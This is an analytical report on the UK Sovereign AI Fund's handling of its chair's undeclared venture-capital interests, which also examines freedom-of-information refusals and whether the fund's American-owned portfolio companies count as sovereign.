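The result is odd because the committee Ashman chairs exercises powers delegated by BTI's board. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that members of public bodies' boards follow a different code, under which they must "declare publicly" any private interests that might conflict with their duties. That duty apparently did not pass to her committee along with the board's powers. Making her role a civil service appointment kept ministers out of the choice but put her under less open rules.

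How much is disclosed depends heavily on the type of post. Saul Klein, the co-founder of Phoenix Court and Ashman's former colleague, held a role at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When someone asked for his interests in a 2024 FOI request, the department replied that it had already published them in its annual report (*Response*, 2024). The public could not read a declaration from Ashman, although she runs a fund that can put public money into Phoenix Court's companies.

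Nigel Boardman, a lawyer who reviewed standards in government, recommended two further measures that the current guidance does not include. He proposed publishing "any material conflicts for all senior appointees", according to the National Audit Office's *Conflicts of Interest Good Practice Guide* (2024). He also proposed that new civil servants should not deal with or promote their former employers for a time. The Committee on Standards in Public Life backed his recommendations in November 2021. The Cabinet Office issued its guidance in June 2022, and 71 per cent of public bodies surveyed for the National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) said they had changed their systems in response.

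Boardman's first recommendation would probably have made Ashman's interests in CuspAI and Olix public. The second could have required her to avoid Phoenix Court altogether this summer, since the fund invested alongside it in July, five months after she left the firm. Senior civil servants who leave government already face similar restrictions, as the Management Code's rules on new jobs apply to them for two years after they leave.

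### The fund's page about Ashman

Sovereign AI titles its page about Ashman a declaration of her conflicts of interest, but most of the page describes how she got the job. Only two sentences concern her interests, and they repeat Narayan's assurance and name no company, fund or former employer.

This page was online by 15 May 2026, although The Citizens reported that it appeared only in October. Stored copies from 15 May and 30 August have the same text, but display the dates "May 2026" and "August 2026". The fund therefore published its assurance before it announced either investment, and did not write it in response to The Citizens' questions. The changing date could easily have misled a reader who found the page in the autumn.

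In August the page still referred to civil servants "within DSIT", a department that no longer existed, although its changing date might have led readers to assume that officials had just reviewed Ashman's arrangements. The new department had an interim permanent secretary by then, but the page does not show whether that official had looked at the arrangements or simply inherited them.

### What the government published about Hogarth and Clifford

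The same department has published much more about other investors. Ian Hogarth, the former chair of the AI Security Institute, and Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI, both have pages listing their interests. These pages show that publishing a venture investor's interests is practical. They do not prove that the department treated Ashman unlawfully, because both men held their posts under the board members' code.

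| | Ashman | Hogarth | Clifford |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holdings** | None named | Names the companies whose shares he sold or arranged not to profit from, and his directorships | Names 40 direct investments (including one he had sold), four held through a partnership and six private funds |
| **Safeguards** | Recusal, in general terms | Share sales, recusal from some procurement, and confidentiality | Fifteen numbered terms |
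| **Value of holdings** | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| **Left out** | All her holdings | Investments that officials considered irrelevant to his role | An advisory role at an investment firm, and most companies held through his own firm |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology withheld the names of Hogarth's other investments because it judged they had nothing to do with the institute's work. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders have to trust the department's view of what was relevant. The department made the same judgement about his wife's investments.

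*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out unusually detailed terms. While he was an adviser, Clifford could not make new investments in a defined list of AI-related fields, or change the size of his existing ones without the permanent secretary's written agreement. He had to stay out of the "discussion or determination" of anything in which he had a financial interest. This covers more than voting, whereas the published assurance about Ashman refers only to "decisions". The terms also stated that the department might release information about Clifford's conflicts under the FOI Act, and he consented to this by accepting the post.

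Even so, Clifford's published list was incomplete. Democracy for Sale found that it did not mention his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, an investment firm focused on AI. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any meetings. The list also left out companies held through Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded. One was Accurx, which had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years. The page listed him as a director of Accurx but did not mention that he had a share in a stake of about 12 per cent.

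Clifford had reportedly told the department about all these interests, but officials had left them off the page, apparently because they considered Entrepreneur First's investments commercially sensitive. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called this a "failure of government". Democracy for Sale later obtained a fuller list, which showed that Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 companies.

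Journalists could find these gaps because they had a list to compare with company filings. Nobody could have made that comparison for Ashman before The Nerve received her statement.

### The grounds for refusing information

Clifford's declaration was itself published in response to an FOI request. Ashman's interests came out in a much stranger way, after a refusal.

Under the FOI Act, a department can refuse a request that would take too long to answer. For central government the limit has long been £600, which equals 24 hours of work at a standard rate of £25 an hour. Officials can count the time needed to find and extract the information, but not the time needed to decide whether to release it. The department refused a request from The Nerve on this ground.

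Twenty-four hours seems a long time to find one person's declared interests. The Cabinet Office tells departments that they should ideally keep senior officials' declarations in a searchable electronic system. The department might argue that a full answer meant checking every company held by all 17 vehicles and deciding which counted as AI companies. That would be a fair reason for not producing a complete list, but a poor one for providing nothing, particularly in an email with the relevant documents attached.

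The exemption for personal data would have been a more serious obstacle. Officials have to decide whether the public's legitimate interest in the information outweighs the person's right to privacy. In its 2024 response on Clifford, the department withheld the value of his shareholdings under this exemption but released the companies' names. That would be a sensible precedent for Ashman.

There is also a precedent for withholding this kind of information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rules on complaints about FOI refusals, and its *Cabinet Office* (2025) concerns an investment fund mentioned in the tax summary Rishi Sunak published as prime minister. The Cabinet Office refused to name the fund, and the Commissioner agreed that the name was exempt as personal data. A civil servant could make a similar claim, but Ashman's interests are in companies that receive money from the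 fund she runs, which gives the public a more direct reason to know about them.

The third ground protects commercial interests. It applies where publication would be likely to harm someone's business, unless the public interest in releasing the information is greater. When The Citizens sent its own FOI request, the department withheld details of investments the fund had not yet announced and the value of individual awards. Withholding unannounced investments is easy to defend, because news of an unfinished deal could scare off other investors or weaken the state's position on price. The value of awards is harder to assess, because a start-up may not want rivals to know how much support it has, but taxpayers have an obvious interest in knowing what they are paying.

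State investors can sometimes withhold a lot of information because it is commercially sensitive. In the ICO's *National Wealth Fund* (2026), the Commissioner allowed that fund, another public investor, to withhold everything it held about its partnership with Amber Fund Management. But commercial sensitivity could hardly justify hiding Ashman's links to CuspAI and Olix once the government had announced both deals. Phoenix Court already names both companies on its website, so the missing information was about Ashman rather than the companies' business.

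### The documents sent by mistake

Ashman gave private financial information to the department, her employer, which then emailed it to a news site. Data protection law requires organisations to keep such information secure, so the department would probably have asked Williamson to delete the files even if they had been uncontroversial, and its request is not evidence of a cover-up.

The disclosure is awkward for the government because these interests became public when an official attached the wrong file, not under any public department policy. Had the official attached the right one, readers would know only that Ashman stood aside over unnamed conflicts, and they would know less about whether Narayan's assurance in May covered anything substantial. Accidental disclosure is a poor substitute for a register because it exposes details that should stay private and reveals nothing about the next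 official with a similar conflict.

Her statement is dated 10 November, after both investments and after The Nerve's request. This does not show that she declared her interests late, since the department should have had a declaration before it offered her the job. An FOI request covers what a department holds when the request arrives, so strictly speaking The Nerve was entitled to ask for an earlier declaration, but it received a newer one. The merger could have prompted a new round of forms, or The Citizens' report could have led officials to ask her for more detail.

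The statement also does not prove that her first declaration was complete. A form that mentioned carried interest in "funds managed by Phoenix Court" would have been true, but a colleague reading it would not have known to keep her away from Olix. Ministers' assurance to Parliament was based on the right facts if the May declaration listed the same vehicles and direct investment as the November one. If something was missing, the permanent secretary could not have agreed safeguards for it, although the omission might have been innocent. The department could clear this up by publishing the date of each declaration and what changed between them.

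### Privacy and publication

The best reason for keeping declarations private is that officials may then declare more. Someone who expects her whole portfolio to appear online has a reason to interpret "relevant" narrowly, instead of declaring everything and letting the department decide what matters. Publication can also affect people who did not choose a public job, such as a spouse or the outside investors in a venture fund. Publishing each recusal immediately could reveal which companies the fund was considering. These are good arguments against publishing everything straight away, but they are much weaker against naming companies once the state has invested in them.

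Publication also makes breaches easier to detect. The permanent secretary knows what Ashman has declared, but founders, rival investors and former colleagues may know what she was actually doing. They can recognise a breach only if they know which companies she is supposed to avoid.

Openness would have helped the government as well. If the August announcement had disclosed that Ashman had an indirect interest in Olix and had taken no part in the deal (assuming that was true), what The Citizens discovered would already have been public. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* expects public organisations to give "timely, transparent and realistic accounts" of their decisions. That general standard does not require publishing one official's holdings, but it fits badly with two sentences that give no specifics.

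### What a fuller declaration would contain

The department could publish a useful declaration for Ashman without revealing what she is worth. On the model of Clifford's page, with a few changes for someone who runs a fund, it would include:

- **Her carried interest**, listing the vehicles or at least stating that she has a share in the profits of LocalGlobe and Latitude funds, with the name of each company in them that the Sovereign AI Fund has backed.
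- **Her direct investments** in AI companies, by name.
- **Relevant family interests**, limited to those that could overlap with the fund's work.
- **The terms of her recusal**, including whether they cover first meetings, computing time, rivals and later sales, and who takes over from her.
- **Any limits on buying, selling or profiting** from her interests while she holds the post.
- **A note for each completed deal** in which she had a conflict, giving the date she stood aside and the name of the person who chaired the committee.
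- **The dates** on which she declared each interest and the department last reviewed it.

The value of her holdings could stay private, as Clifford's did, though the department might give broad bands so readers could tell a trivial interest from a large one. The department should already have most of the rest in its files. The list of carried interests would need the most work, because Phoenix Court's funds keep buying and selling shares, and the department would have to agree with the firm how often to update it.

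## Whether companies with American owners and investors are sovereign

The Citizens also asked whether the fund's choices fit its purpose of strengthening Britain's position in AI. It reported that four of the nine companies then known to have received equity or computing time were ultimately American-owned. Darling probably published the same finding in July, when he wrote that FOI replies to his organisation, The New Contract, put the figure at "more than one in three".

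The New Contract has a reason to present the figure starkly, because it campaigns on the issue and signed ARTICLE 19's *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026), which urged the prime minister to make the economy less dependent on Big Tech. But the underlying information came from the government.

### The four companies

EMEA Finance lists all nine companies. The fund had bought shares in Callosum, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs. Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey had received only computing time.

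Darling did not name the four American-owned companies, and only Isomorphic Labs is easy to identify. It uses AI to design medicines, grew out of Google DeepMind and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). The state therefore bought shares in at least one American-owned company. It is unclear which companies the other three are, or whether the fund bought shares in any of them.

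"Ultimately American-owned" can describe very different companies. Isomorphic's parent is one of the world's largest corporations. Other start-ups have British founders and staff but a Delaware holding company, because American investors often prefer one. The fund seems to expect some applicants like this, since Travers Smith says it will pay the legal fees of an overseas start-up that wants to "flip" into a UK company. If the other three companies are like this, the finding is less alarming than it sounds, and their American ownership is partly reversible.

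It also matters what each company received, because free computing time gives taxpayers no shares in return.

The 44 per cent figure is out of date because the fund has since backed CuspAI, Olix, Augur, Fractile and the defence firm Agon. If none of these five has an American parent, the proportion falls to 29 per cent (four of 14). The fund made most of the original nine choices before Ashman arrived, so the finding is better evidence about its strategy than about her.

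### Five ways for a company to be British

People who disagree about whether a company is British are often using different tests:

- Place of incorporation determines which country's company law applies. It is easy to check but proves little, because a foreign group can register a British subsidiary in a day or so.
- The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. It can appoint the directors of the companies below it, and its own government can give it orders.
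- The nationality of shareholders matters mostly when one of them has enough votes, board seats or vetoes to direct the company.
- The location of staff and technology determines where the wages and know-how accumulate, and what Britain would still have after a quarrel with the owner.
- Government control means the British state can actually prevent something, such as a sale or the withdrawal of a service.

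Isomorphic passes some of these tests and fails others. The UK government correctly called it "London-founded and headquartered" in *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, but its parent is Alphabet.

Research described in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* estimates that Britain hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. To show why control matters, Darling gives the example of Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its most capable models from users worldwide when the American government placed export controls on the company. British users would have lost access even if the models had been running in a British data centre.

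### CuspAI, Olix and Augur

Jeff Bezos's investment in CuspAI is weak evidence of American control. His investment firm first bought shares in the July round, in which investors together bought only about 17 per cent of the company. Kleiner Perkins and NEA, the American venture firms that led the round, probably have more influence, because lead investors often get board seats or vetoes. CuspAI has its headquarters in Cambridge, and its shareholders also include the Singaporean and Dutch states.

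The Nerve traced Phoenix Court's holdings in CuspAI and Olix through Companies House, which suggests that investors own shares in the British companies directly rather than through an American parent. The shareholder agreements would show whether any foreign investor can block a decision, but they are private.

Olix took seed money from American investors, whose percentage stakes shrink when the company issues new shares to others. An investor who owned 15 per cent before this year's two funding rounds and bought no more shares would now own about 10.6 per cent, if both valuations include the new money. That is too little to control the company unless the investor negotiated special rights.

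Olix's supply chain limits its independence more than its American shareholders do. Britain has no factory that makes the most advanced chips, so Olix will probably have to manufacture abroad. American export rules can also apply to foreign-made chips if American technology was used to make them. Both limits would remain if British investors replaced all of Olix's American shareholders.

Phoenix Court, the shareholder at the centre of the conflict-of-interest question, is a London firm, so its investments count in CuspAI's and Olix's favour under the nationality test. But a British venture firm can raise its money from foreign investors.

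The fund announced its investment in Augur in October. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur* describes the company's product as a "UK sovereign" platform for protecting public spaces and critical infrastructure. The platform uses machine learning to detect unusual behaviour and follow incidents across many cameras and other sensors. Augur's founding team includes two former engineers from Palantir, the American data company whose work for the NHS has long been controversial. Augur will train its systems on Isambard-AI, which runs on American chips.

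The founders' old jobs are weak evidence of foreign control. An engineer who has left Palantir no longer takes orders from it, and Palantir doesn't get a vote in a company because a former employee founded it. Large American firms also employ many of the people in London who could build such a product, so a rule against backing their former employees would exclude many good founders. It would be more worrying if Palantir owned shares in Augur, supplied essential software or had a right to buy the company, but none of this has been shown. Because the product monitors public places, it would also be useful to know who can see the footage and whether a British customer could keep the system running without Augur.

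### What the government means by sovereignty

The government gave its fullest account of what it means by sovereignty in a Lords exchange on 1 June 2026. The minister said it means ensuring Britain has the "capability, access and influence" it needs for important technologies to serve its interests. She said the fund was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers or achieve total self-sufficiency. Several peers wanted more, including Lady Berger, who listed countries that are paying for their own AI models, and another peer who feared that Britain was relying too heavily on "the powerful tech bros of America". The minister replied that the fund concentrates on fields where Britain can realistically develop an advantage.

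This is a sensible position for a medium-sized country. Even Darling, a critic, accepts that Britain cannot be entirely independent of the US and China. The fund calls its approach a "sovereign edge", as opposed to a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. If other countries depend on a British chip or drug-discovery system, Britain has something to bargain with when it needs foreign technology.

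But the government has not said how much capability is enough. Onwurah (2026) asked Narayan in a letter of 31 March what "minimum capability" Britain needed in AI. Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April that sovereignty was "complex and multifaceted", but did not give a minimum. He described several programmes, including the new fund, which would back potential global winners and ensure "they have a stake in Britain".

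Official definitions have also varied. According to Chambers' *What is sovereign AI and what is safe AI use*, the AI minister defined sovereignty this year as a state's ability to have "strategic leverage" over the technology. In June, Narayan told Parliament that the fund's purpose was "resilience, choice and influence" and that it helps companies remain "anchored in the UK". Sovereign AI wrote in May of "capital, infrastructure, and strategic control".

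The differences between anchoring, influence and strategic control are clearer when the terms are applied to a particular company. Isomorphic is anchored in London and may well give Britain some influence, but it is much harder to argue that Britain has strategic control of it.

The government knows that the definition is unsettled. In March, Onwurah told the Commons that, according to the digital minister, no single internationally recognised definition existed and officials were working on one (Hansard, 2026). In July, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that ministers had so far resisted listing the country's sovereign capabilities, citing national security. That is a fair reason to keep some details secret, because a hostile state could use a full list to see what Britain lacks, but it is a weaker reason for not saying whether a company with an American parent can qualify.

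### Companies that are sold or move abroad

Critics worry most that state money could help build a company that an American corporation then buys, or that moves to California to be near its customers and investors. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, describes a version of this problem, arguing that British AI companies struggle to grow without large early customers and that the country's innovation ends up building "capabilities for overseas businesses".

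In its May strategy, the fund cited DeepMind and Arm as examples of success. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm. DeepMind and Arm still employ many people in Britain, and DeepMind produced Isomorphic, another London company. But their foreign owners receive most of the profits and make the final decisions.

Darling reports that the government attached no conditions to the fund's investments, which he says leaves the state "helpless" to prevent a company from relocating or selling itself to a technology giant. Travers Smith likewise says the fund does not require companies to stay and relies on "incentives, not mandates". The right of first refusal attached to some computing awards does not let the state veto a sale.

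"Helpless" goes too far, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which Narayan cites in his letter, lets ministers block a takeover that threatens national security. Buyers must seek approval before taking more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of AI and computing hardware, so an American company could not buy Olix without the government's knowledge. But the Act does not let ministers block a sale only because Britain would lose a promising business, and it does not stop founders from moving.

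Travers Smith thinks incentives are probably the right approach, because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. A good argument for this is that founders with several offers can refuse money that bans them from leaving the UK, so strict conditions could leave the fund with weaker companies that have no other offers. Milder conditions might avoid this problem. For example, a company that moved abroad within five years could be required to repay the value of its free computing time. A successful company could easily afford that, so the condition would protect public money better than sovereignty.

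It is unclear whether the incentives are strong enough. In the Lords, a peer said the real difficulty was keeping companies once they were ready to grow, and Travers Smith says the fund "does not obviously fix" the shortage of British capital at that stage. The minister pointed to public computing, government purchasing and the amount of foreign investment in Britain. Foreign investment is a weak answer to a concern about losing companies to foreign investors. Government purchasing is a better one, and the December contracts for Olix, Fractile and Lumai are the kind of early order that ai@cam said British companies lacked.

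A foreign sale could also be profitable for the fund. If an American company bought CuspAI for five times its July valuation, a £10 million state investment would become about £50 million, ignoring later dilution. The sale would count as a failure only under a definition of sovereignty that includes British control.

### Why a vague test makes favouritism harder to rule out

A spokesperson told EMEA Finance that the fund assesses "technical merit, commercial potential, and strategic relevance to UK priorities". These are reasonable criteria, but many AI companies could claim to meet all three. With so many applicants, the fund has to reject some companies that do, and outsiders cannot see how it chooses among them.

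If two British chip start-ups applied, both with good engineers, plausible customers and obvious strategic relevance, the fund might choose the one backed by LocalGlobe. Officials could truthfully say that it met the test, but they could have said the same about the other. That vagueness is not evidence of abuse, but a more exact test might cover whether the company has a British parent, whether a foreign investor can veto its decisions, and whether customers could keep using the product if an overseas supplier withdrew. Outsiders could then compare companies on at least some of these points. They would still have to take the fund's word on confidential technical matters, and every venture investor relies partly on judgement.

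Some of the fund's published criteria are specific enough to apply. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* says the fund awards computing time to companies held back by a lack of large-scale infrastructure, and an expert could check whether a company meets that condition. The fund's May strategy says it will concentrate on fields where government backing can "play a decisive role".

CuspAI and Olix work in fields that are stated priorities, AI for science and efficient computing. It is harder to see how the fund played a decisive role, since neither company was short of private money and the order for Olix's chips came from a different programme. On this criterion, critics can reasonably argue that the two investments were odd choices for a fund that says it usually invests early.

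The CuspAI and Olix deals were not unusual for this fund, though. In May it joined Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round, where its usual maximum investment would have been well under 1 per cent of the total, and it had probably decided to do so before Ashman started. In November it joined another very large round, for Fractile. The fund therefore also backs big, popular deals outside Phoenix Court's companies, and probably did so before she arrived, which makes her private interests a less likely explanation for the choice of CuspAI and Olix.
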